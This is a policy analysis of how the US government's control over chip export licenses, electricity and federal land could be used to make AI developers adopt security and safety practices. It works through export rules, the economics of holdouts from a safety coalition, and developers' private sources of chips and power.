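# Access to chips, power and federal land tied to AI developers' security and safety practices

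## What the government controls and what developers need from it

AI developers need advanced chips, large amounts of electricity, and land for data centers. Governments control part of that supply. In the United States, federal agencies license chip exports, lease public land, and regulate parts of the electricity system. Since 2024, officials have begun to ask companies for something in return, mostly better protection against theft and smuggling. A condition here is something a developer or data-center operator must do to get or keep a government benefit. A company can avoid a condition, unlike an ordinary legal duty, by giving up the benefit.

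The companies at issue are frontier developers and the cloud and data-center firms that supply them with computing power. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models that are among the most capable at the time.

### Who decides on each input

Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips working on one job for weeks or months. Operators mount the chips in servers, wire the servers together, cool them and run them around the clock, and the largest sites draw hundreds of megawatts. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order President Biden signed that January, counts data centers, the power plants and storage that supply them, and the transmission lines that connect them as AI infrastructure. It defines a frontier AI data center as one that can develop, within a reasonable time, a model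 that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art.

President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, but its site criteria still describe the problem well. It directed officials to look for land with suitable slopes and soil, nearby high-voltage lines with unused capacity, fast telecommunications links and few legal restrictions. It also directed them to prefer sites outside regions with persistently bad air and away from federally protected waters, because building near those waters requires extra permits.

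| Input | What the developer needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for a US site | A contract with a seller | Buyer and seller |
| Chips for a foreign site | An export license, or a rule that makes one unnecessary | Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) |
| Private land | Zoning and building approval | Local and state governments |
| Federal land | A lease or right of way | The agency that manages the land, such as Defense, Energy or Interior |
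| Electricity | A grid connection and a supply of power | Utilities and grid operators, under state and federal regulators |
| Environmental permits | Approval for emissions and for work near protected waters | Federal and state agencies |

Authority over electricity is the most scattered, and no single official can grant or refuse power to a data center the way one bureau can refuse an export license. A large new user needs interconnection, meaning the approval and equipment that connect a power plant or large user to the grid. The local utility, often together with a regional grid operator, studies whether existing lines can carry the load and what the user must pay to strengthen them. State commissions regulate retail service and rates, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales.

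Fewer developers need federal land, since most build on private sites. Biden's order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites they could lease out for frontier data centers, and the Interior Department to find land where companies could build power plants for those centers.

### How an export license works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces US export controls on most commercial technology, including advanced chips. An export license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. *§ 740.1 Introduction* defines a license exception as a standing authorization to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise require a license. Instead of applying for a license, the exporter determines whether the shipment qualifies for the exception and is responsible if that judgment is wrong.

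BIS sorts destination countries into lists called country groups. These groups affect which license exceptions exporters can use and, for some goods, determine whether they need a license. A country can be in several groups. Group A:5 is among the most favored. Each D group marks a concern: D:1 is for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

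Suppose a US chip company sells 2,000 of its best AI chips to a Malaysian firm for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) breaks the seller's decision into seven steps. The seller first determines whether US rules apply to the chips. The chips may well be made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States, but the rules also cover certain foreign-made products of American technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS has kept the worldwide reach of this provision for advanced computing chips. Next, the seller classifies the goods on the Commerce Control List, where the strongest AI chips fall under 3A090.a and servers built around them under 4A090.a. The seller then checks for outright prohibitions, looks up the destination, and screens the customer to establish who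 will receive the chips and what they will do with them.

The destination step had a different result before November 2026. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide license requirements for advanced chips. But from May 2025 BIS declined to enforce it, so in practice a sale to a Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent needed no license. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, rescinded the worldwide requirement and imposed a new one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher than normal risk that buyers would divert chips. The seller in the example therefore looks for a license exception and, if none fits, applies for a license. BIS can approve the application, approve it with conditions, or refuse it.

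License terms can be specific. Terms in the Federal Register (2026) cap a seller's total chip shipments to China and Macau at 50% of what it ships to customers in the United States. The seller must also show that the sales will not divert factory capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips remotely.

Whether the chips need a license depends on who owns the Malaysian site as much as on where it is. If the buyer were Microsoft, or any other company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the new license requirement would not apply, provided the exporter filed certain reports. If the buyer were a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the seller would have needed a license even before the November rule. BIS introduced the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries in November 2023 and confirmed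 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had never lapsed.

Once the chips arrive, the Malaysian owner might rent them to a company in Shanghai. For years this was lawful without a license because BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule limits this by requiring a license from anyone who exports or transfers the chips knowing that a data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers after delivery. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online retailers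 and social media companies.

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies to the total across linked data centers, so an operator cannot stay under it by splitting one customer's workload among them.

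License requirements can depend on both the country group and the individual buyer, as they do for the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026, BIS's rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* moved the country from the D:3 and D:4 lists to A:5, which opened new license exceptions for most goods. BIS kept the license requirement for advanced chips but exempted listed recipients, which were Emirati government agencies, the Emirati AI company G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies. BIS can also approve a foreign recipient in advance as a validated end user, which can then receive listed goods without a license for each shipment.

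All of this concerns chips that leave the country or are already abroad. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.13 Export* begins with a shipment or transmission out of the United States, which doesn't include trucking chips from a warehouse in California to a data center in Texas. Every item inside the United States falls under the bureau's jurisdiction, but its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that a license is required only where another provision requires one. Even the 2023 requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies covers, in the bureau's words, "all destinations outside the United States." A seller may not go ahead with a domestic sale knowing that the buyer is about to smuggle the chips abroad. Otherwise, a US company buying chips for a US site needs no export license, so BIS has no license to which it could attach a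 condition. Any leverage the government has through these inputs over a developer that builds only in the United States must therefore come mostly from land and power.

### Security practices and safety practices

Security practices protect assets from people who should not have access to them. A frontier developer's most valuable asset is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Chips also need protection because smugglers can divert them, as do buildings because intruders could enter or sabotage them.

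Safety practices deal with what a model can do, and does, even when it hasn't been stolen. A developer might test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The developer might also train the model to refuse such requests, monitor users for misuse, or delay a release until the safeguards are better.

Biden's order treated security and safety separately. It used the term "lab-security measures" for steps against physical, cyber and other threats to a data center and the information inside it. It listed evaluating and managing the risks of powerful future models as further work that national security would require.

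Poor security can undo good safety work, because a thief who has the weights can strip out the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. But good security cannot make up for missing safety work, since a company could guard its data center perfectly and still train a dangerous model inside it.

Most of the conditions that governments have imposed so far concern security, and those on the Malaysian shipment are typical. Customer screening, shipment reports and limits on Chinese access all help BIS control where chips are and who uses them, but none of these conditions requires anyone to test a model. BIS justified the November rule partly by citing dangerous uses of AI, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, which safety testers also look for. The rule's remedy was to keep computing power away from certain users, and it lets approved users decide what to train with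 that power and how carefully. The terms on American supply in the China licenses have little to do with either security or safety practices. They are closer to industrial policy, which is government support to build up chosen domestic industries or firms.

### Holdouts and club benefits

Developers could also form a safety coalition, a group that commits to shared safety and security practices, such as testing each new model for dangerous abilities and delaying its release if the results are bad. Membership takes money and time, while much of the gain goes to everybody. A holdout is a company that stays outside the coalition but still gains from its members' restraint. It is safer if fewer dangerous models reach the public, and it can take the members' customers while they are still testing.

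Suppose there are five developers. Each one that joins a coalition loses 10 by restraining itself, and its restraint is worth 4 to every developer, including itself. If all five join, each gains 5 × 4 = 20 and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. A developer that leaves while the other four stay gains 4 × 4 = 16 and loses nothing. All five have this same incentive to leave, and if they all do, each ends up with zero. More generally, if a developer loses *c* by joining and its restraint is worth *b* to each of *n* developers, the problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *n* × *b*. Everyone is then better off with a full coalition than with none, but each developer is better off leaving it.

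A club benefit is one that members of a group receive and outsiders can be denied. If members also get a club benefit worth *v*, joining is worthwhile once *v* is greater than *c* − *b*, which is 6 in the example. The benefit encourages joining only if outsiders are excluded from it. A new transmission line that lowers power costs for a whole region is very valuable, but it gives a holdout no reason to join because the holdout gets the cheaper power too.

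Licenses, leases and grid connections go to named companies, so a government could in principle grant them only to members. The Emirati list already works somewhat like this. In July 2026 it included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic. Companies can ask BIS to add them, but the Federal Register text does not tie approval to testing models. For Emirati businesses that want the broadest license exception, the stated test is US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's record of compliance.

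The value of *v* also varies by developer because it depends on the outside option, the best a developer can do without the government's input. Faster export licenses are worth little to a company with no plans to build abroad, and a federal lease is worth little to one that already has land and power. A developer in that position may also be the holdout that a coalition most needs to recruit.

The question is whether governments can use access to chips, power and land to make joining a safety coalition worthwhile for the developers most tempted to stay out. They would also have to keep the arrangement from becoming ordinary industrial policy, in which favored firms collect the benefits and the safety commitments become a formality.

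## How shortages of chips, power and sites create leverage

Control over an input gives a government leverage only if the input is scarce and developers cannot easily replace it. Empty desert is plentiful, so an agency leasing it to a data-center company can ask for little in return. Memory chips are scarce, but no US agency decides which American companies get them, and the two largest makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. Grid power is scarce and governments regulate it, but a developer that can generate enough electricity on its own site has less reason to bargain for it.

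### When a developer accepts conditions

A developer accepts conditions when

*V* − *C* ≥ *O*

Here *V* is the value of access, or what the developer expects to earn from a project if it gets the government's input. *C* is the cost of compliance, which includes spending on guards, audits and secure hardware, and what the developer loses by turning away customers or waiting for approvals. *O* is the value of the outside option, or what the developer expects to earn without the input.

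A developer will therefore accept a condition only if it costs no more than *V* − *O*. A campus could be worth $30 billion to its owner and still give the government no leverage if the owner could build it just as quickly and cheaply without the government's help. The same is true if the input is plentiful or the government has no power to withhold it. In all these cases *O* equals *V*, so the developer will turn down any condition that costs it anything. In the earlier example of five developers, the club benefit *v* is *V* − *O* for a benefit that only coalition members can get.

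### Shortages in late 2026

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. In November 2026 the group estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips.

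Waiting times for chips can change within months. The bank UBS estimated in February 2024 that buyers of Nvidia's H100 were waiting three to four months, down from as many as 11 months in late 2023. A chip shortage could ease before an agency opens a program designed around it.

Memory is especially short. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (Android Authority, December 3, 2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and phone shipments to fall about 14%. Phone makers and their customers are bearing much of the shortage, while AI companies with supply contracts pay more for memory but can still build.

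Electricity takes longer to arrange. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the large cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, warned that new sites needing more than 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years for a connection. Power plants face delays too, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that those completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years to get from a connection request to commercial operation. Upgrades to existing lines can be quicker, but they often add little capacity compared with what AI companies want. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a two-year federal project that should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia, less than a third of what a one-gigawatt campus needs.

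Sites with power are harder to find than land alone. Approval times for private sites vary widely. A project on federal land usually also needs a federal environmental review, unless it qualifies for an exemption. In 2023, Congress set deadlines of two years for a full review and one year for a shorter one, but agencies can extend them. A federal site could therefore be ready later than a private one, in which case offering a lease would give the government very little leverage.

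Power seems to be the main limit on building new campuses in the United States, though industry leaders disagree. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. Two months later C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, said customers had told him that they had arranged their power years earlier and that TSMC's output was the bottleneck. Both may be right, because a company that secured power early runs short of chips first, while one that started late runs short of power. A federal power program would therefore have more leverage over companies that started late.

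The largest data center builders have kept finding power. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It rose from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100 chips that month to 300,000 by June 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating site by power, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment.

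Money could also become the limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A company that cannot afford enough chips to fill a campus gains little from getting power early.

### A one-gigawatt campus

Suppose a developer is building a one-gigawatt campus, slightly larger than Colossus 2. The figures here are illustrative. A federal program can deliver power at the start of 2028, a year before private power would arrive. The developer has already paid for the buildings and chips, so those costs are the same either way. Once running, the campus earns $6 billion a year after operating costs. The chips will be obsolete at the end of 2032, regardless of when the developer first switches them on.

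The campus runs for five years and earns $30 billion with federal power, compared with four years and $24 billion with private power. The developer would therefore accept conditions that cost it up to $6 billion.

If private power instead came only three months after federal power, the campus would run for four and three-quarter years without the government's help and earn $28.5 billion. The developer would then accept a compliance cost of at most $1.5 billion.

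| Private power arrives | Value of access | Outside option | Highest acceptable compliance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months after federal power | $30 billion | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| 3 months after | $30 billion | $28.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| At the same time | $30 billion | $30 billion | $0 |

If the government asked for a security program that cost $2 billion, the developer would agree in the first case and refuse in the second, even though the campus is worth the same in both.

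Price matters as well as timing. If the private power came three months later and cost $1 billion more over the life of the project, the value of the outside option would fall to $27.5 billion. The developer would then accept up to $2.5 billion in compliance costs, enough to cover the security program.

The cost of a delay also depends on how chips lose value. If they last five years from the day the developer switches them on, a late start only postpones the income. With a 10% discount rate and payments at the end of each year, a one-year delay costs the developer about $2.1 billion in today's money, and a three-month delay about $0.5 billion. Real chips probably fall in between, because they wear out with use but also lose value as better ones reach the market.

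Developers will also discount a promise they doubt. Suppose the developer must pay for compliance in advance, sees only an even chance that the federal power will arrive on time, and will have to wait for private power if it doesn't. In the original example, this halves the highest acceptable costs, to $3 billion and $750 million. An agency with a record of delivering on schedule can therefore ask developers for more.

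Some conditions delay a project instead of adding direct expenses. Each month of delay costs this developer $500 million, so an approval process that held up the campus for three months would cancel the benefit of getting power three months early. Safety conditions could be a particular problem if officials insisted on finishing a review before the campus opened. A requirement to test models once the campus was running would cost the developer much less.

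### Government control over domestic chip supply

Two legal tools could extend the government's leverage to chips sold inside the United States, which need no export license. One is a purchase priority for American buyers, and the other is the president's power to direct industrial supply under the Defense Production Act.

Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the purchase priority in the GAIN AI Act of 2025. Under the text published by the Senate Banking Committee, a chip seller would need a license to supply advanced chips to any company that is located or headquartered in a "country of concern," such as China, or whose ultimate parent is. To get the license, the seller would have to announce the chips publicly and certify that US persons had a right of first refusal. The seller would also have to fill all outstanding US orders (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes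 Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025) and could not offer foreign buyers better prices.

The GAIN AI Act has not become law. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, by 77 votes to 20. White House adviser David Sacks had already urged senators to remove it, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025), and the House version of the defense bill did not contain it. By December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that negotiators would probably leave it out. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) recounts that they did so after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Congressional leaders have agreed to add three other chip bills to this year's defense bill, but not the GAIN AI Act. Those bills cover sales to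 China, the tracking of exported chips, and chipmaking equipment.

Critics questioned both the need for the bill and its likely effects. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* leaves open whether American buyers faced a shortage. Nvidia's comments had fed worries about a shortage, but the company later distinguished between chips for sale and chips for rent in the cloud. Cloud companies can have every chip rented out while the manufacturer still has stock to sell. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the bill would lower the value of American chips abroad because foreign buyers would know they could lose any deal at the last minute. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, from the think tank CSIS, objects that the bill covered older chips that posed no threat to national security.

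The bill's main weakness for a safety coalition is that it would give every American buyer the same priority, whether or not the buyer joined. Congress could reserve the priority for companies that met security and safety conditions, but it would still help members only when they could not get enough chips through ordinary orders. The priority would also free up few of the best chips at present. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200 chips there, Faisal reports, although it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

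The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already contains a milder version of the idea in its license terms for H200-class chips bound for China. The seller must certify that US supply is sufficient, but it makes that judgment itself and does not have to offer the chips to American buyers first.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 could give the government much more control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Its allocation power also lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and attach conditions. In principle, a president could order a chipmaker to reserve part of its output for developers that protect their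 model weights to a given standard.

Such an order would give the government more leverage by worsening the developer's alternative to a deal. In the second case above, private power was only three months away, and the developer would accept at most $1.5 billion in costs. If the government could also keep chips from that developer, a campus with private power would earn almost nothing, and the developer might accept nearly $30 billion in costs. Conditions backed by that much leverage would work much like regulation, and developers would have strong reasons to challenge them in court.

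Before using Title I, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. A general wish for safer AI would not satisfy that test. Protecting model weights from foreign governments seems easier to connect to national defense than testing models before release, so even this power may suit security conditions better than safety conditions.

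In 2026 the Trump administration has used a different part of the act, Title III, for energy. It lets the government pay for new production capacity through loans, purchases and subsidies. President Trump formally determined that transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment were essential to national defense, and the Energy Department then offered up to $50 million for the Virginia and West Virginia project. It also put $42 million toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Roll Call noted that Republicans in competitive races appeared at both announcements, weeks before the midterm elections. This spending can ease power shortages, but it does not let the government decide which AI developers get the electricity. It also shows how easily officials can use broad defense powers for ordinary industrial policy.

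Congress may soon narrow Title I of the Defense Production Act. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the act to 2031 but let the president use Title I priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of August the Senate had no companion bill.

Congress has been renewing the Defense Production Act for months at a time. In December 2025 it moved the expiration date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then extended the act to December 11, according to a draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A developer planning a campus that will take years to build has little reason to accept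 burdensome conditions in return for chip priority under a power that could lapse within days.

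## How developers can do without government-controlled inputs

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The chips in those clusters needed no export license. Power and sites are harder to arrange than chip purchases, but developers have found private sources of both. Developers with better private sources will give up less in exchange for the government's help.

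### Chips

A company that buys chips for a US site only has to pay the market price and wait for delivery. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion.

Some of these companies also design chips. Google has used its own, called TPUs, since 2015. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, largely because of its TPUs. Designing chips takes years and makes sense only for companies that will use huge numbers of them. Other developers can buy chips from these companies, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026. Google still needs outside manufacturers and the same scarce memory as everyone else.

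Renting computing capacity takes the least money up front and lets a developer avoid buying chips, but the cloud company still has to find power. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts of capacity in Vineland, New Jersey. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis of on-site power for the data firm Cleanview, puts the price at $11.6 million per megawatt each year. Nebius is to deliver the capacity in nine stages, seven of which depend on an on-site gas plant whose air permit has been hard to get.

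Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these five companies for nearly all of their computing power. Plenty of capacity is left to rent, since the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world total. But a large cloud company, which may also be a competitor, usually controls OpenAI's and Anthropic's access.

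Developers outside the United States could turn to Chinese chips, but there are very few. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Chinese production of AI chips was 1–4% of the American level in 2025 and expect only 1–2% in 2026. China has enough power and land to run every chip it can make, so a buyer in Brazil would compete with Chinese developers for them. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US export rules. Some buyers get American chips from smugglers, which is illegal and undercuts the conditions that lawful buyers accept.

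For most foreign developers, renting from an American cloud company is a better substitute. The November 2026 rule on remote access leaves most of them free to do so. License requirements are therefore a greater burden on a foreign company that wants to own a data center than on one that only wants to train a model.

### Power

Generating electricity on site has become the main way to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Thomas counted 59 US data centers, most not yet built, with plans to generate a total of about 90 gigawatts on site, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 gigawatts of that was running in mid-2026.

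On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but its cost is small compared with the revenue at stake. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that an off-grid plant for one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. They estimate that a frontier developer selling access to its models can earn $100 billion a year from that gigawatt, enough to repay the plant in 20 days. A company that only rents out computing power earns much less, and at the price Microsoft is paying Nebius, it would need about five months of revenue to repay the plant.

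Most of the planned plants burn gas. The energy data firm Enverus finds that engines, smaller turbines and fuel cells typically start running in 18 to 24 months, compared with up to 80 months for the large, efficient gas plants that utilities prefer. xAI was much faster in Memphis, where it brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and had its first chips running by early September. Its two Colossus sites now have about 1.5 gigawatts of turbines.

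Newcomers will find it hard to buy turbines because the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Some are trying unusual suppliers. The data center builder Crusoe, for example, ordered 29 turbines with a total capacity of 1.21 gigawatts for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant product.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it and emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, which makes air permits easier to get. In May 2026 Nebius signed a ten-year agreement worth up to $2.6 billion with Bloom Energy, the leading manufacturer. The first phase guarantees about 250 megawatts, so Nebius will pay at most about $1 million per megawatt each year, less than a tenth of what Microsoft pays for the computing. Bloom can make only about 1 gigawatt of fuel cells a year and aims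 to reach 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, while a single Oracle and OpenAI project in New Mexico is due to use 2.45 gigawatts.

Batteries absorb the sudden swings in demand during AI training, which gas equipment is often too slow to follow, but they cannot replace a power plant. The batteries planned for Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, could supply 339 megawatts for only two hours.

A contract with an existing power plant avoids the wait for equipment. Meta has one with the power company Vistra for 2.1 gigawatts of nuclear power. The data center still needs a power line, though, and a direct connection to the plant can involve regulators again because it may leave less power for other customers. Holbrook and colleagues describe a Texas arrangement, approved in May 2026, between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center. In such arrangements, Texas has required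 data centers to cut their use or switch to backup power during grid emergencies, so that the plant can return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

On-site power doesn't free a developer from government either. Gas plants need air permits, which state and local agencies usually issue under federal standards. New Mexico also blocked a pipeline that would have fueled the Oracle and OpenAI project. But a developer can choose which state to build in. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, just across the border from the data center in Memphis, and Mississippi let the turbines run without an air permit for up to a year as temporary units. If one state attached demanding safety conditions to its permits, developers would probably build their next plants in another state.

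Forecasts of how much on-site power will arrive vary widely. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders, while Enverus expects on-site plants to meet 22.5 gigawatts of new data center demand from 2026 to 2030, or about 36% of the capacity added. Thomas expects 5 to 13 gigawatts to be running by the end of 2027. For comparison, US data centers, including crypto mines, drew about 64 gigawatts from the grid in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026).

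Even expensive on-site power greatly reduces what a developer will give up for a grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt US data center worth about $10 billion over its life. In the model, a one-year delay costs the owner $543 million, and a 50% rise in electricity prices costs $221 million. If a federal program could connect the site a year before the utility would, a developer with no other source of power would accept conditions costing up to $543 million. If the developer could build a gas plant just as quickly and pay 50% more for electricity, it would accept conditions costing only up to $221 million.

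### Private land and state incentives

Developers rarely need federal land. Wyoming has a lot of it, but all of the state's data center projects are on private ranch land or in industrial parks, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026). The projects include a 960-acre Meta campus and a 716-acre Google site. Thomas found that some developers choose existing industrial parks because a project there can skip an 18-month state review.

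Three Energy Department sites give a rough idea of the federal share of planned data center capacity. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* describes a 10-gigawatt data center at Portsmouth, Ohio, and a project at Paducah, Kentucky, with 2 gigawatts of gas power. A third project, at Savannah River in South Carolina, would have another 2 gigawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Together they total about 14 gigawatts. Thomas's figures imply that developers have planned somewhat less than 360 gigawatts nationwide, so the three sites make up about 4%. This estimate leaves out federal projects with no published size and counts generating capacity as data center capacity. Still, the federal share would have to more than double to reach 10%.

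The Army has also offered land at nine bases, but developers must supply their own power, as Udinmwen reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026). A company that can supply its own power can often build on private land too.

States compete for these projects with money and quick approvals. In the Carnegie model, typical state tax breaks are worth about $338 million to a 100-megawatt data center, about as much as avoiding six months of delay. Ohio has a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants, with no public hearing. In New Mexico, Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax abatement for the Oracle and OpenAI project. A federal agency offering land with conditions attached has to compete with these state and local incentives.

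### Building abroad

The United Arab Emirates was the fastest of the ten countries in the Carnegie model. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which draws on the same model, reports that connecting a 100-megawatt data center there took about 22 months before the Iran war, compared with two years in the United States. The model estimates that a three-month delay costs $178 million, so the two-month lead would be worth about $120 million, or only roughly 1% of the project's value.

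The evidence for the Emirati figure is also thin. When the research organization GovAI compared costs in *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, no one had built a data center of 100 megawatts or more there. GovAI found that total costs were similar in the two countries, though energy was cheaper in the United States. It suggested that American companies might want Emirati sites for the subsidies or as a hedge against delays at home.

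The war has probably erased the Emirati advantage. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March 2026 and were still offline in July. Phillips-Robins and colleagues had estimated that an Emirati data center was worth 3.5% more than an American one. If the war adds six months of delay, 10% to construction costs and an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of capital spending, the Emirati site is worth 1.7% less. In their scenario of a longer war, it is worth 7.8% less. These figures are illustrative because good data on the war's effects are scarce. Satellite images suggest that work on the largest Emirati campus has continued.

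Building in the Gulf can also increase a company's dependence on Washington. The Emirati company G42 had sought 100,000 advanced chips a year but had received only a first batch before BIS loosened its rules in July 2026.

Canada and Finland are safer alternatives, and the November 2026 rule requires no license for most chip shipments to either country. In the Carnegie model, both rank behind the United States but would overtake it if American projects took a year longer. Germany, where a project takes about 42 months, would be a poor substitute.

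### Strong and weak alternatives

| Developer or operator | Chips | Power and sites | Where US government help matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest US companies | Buy at home, and some design their own | Can pay for private sites and power plants | Chip exports to some countries, and very large sites |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Rent from large cloud companies | Lease sites, often with on-site power | Mostly through their landlords |
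| Small US firms | Rent | Struggle to finance a power plant | Power, sites and loans |
| Foreign operators in license-required countries | Need a license or rent from others | Depend on local supply | Chip licenses |

Small firms are at a disadvantage because on-site power requires so much money early. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem that stops many projects. Lenders want a reliable customer, and customers want a credible schedule before they sign. The developer cannot offer that schedule until it has paid deposits on equipment, which it needs loans to do.

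Foreign operators in countries such as Malaysia also have to compete with American-owned sites nearby that are exempt from the license requirement.

The largest US companies have few such problems. Microsoft signed contracts for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site power in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and little land, but Thomas found that they had leased sites with more than 10 gigawatts of on-site power.

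Using access as a reward for safety is difficult because the companies a safety coalition most needs, those that can train the most capable models, are also the most able to turn down the government's offer. The government has much more leverage over a small data center firm or a Malaysian operator, but their membership would do less to make frontier models safer.

Rich companies have nonetheless sought federal help. SB Energy, owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is leasing the Portsmouth site. The energy company NextEra and the investment firm Brookfield are partners at Paducah, where federal officials expect more than $100 billion of private investment. Energy Department sites appeal to developers because many already have high-voltage lines, and developers there can expect faster permits and less trouble from zoning boards and neighbors, according to NOTUS. Money cannot always solve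 those problems, as when New Mexico blocked the pipeline for OpenAI and Oracle's well-funded project there.

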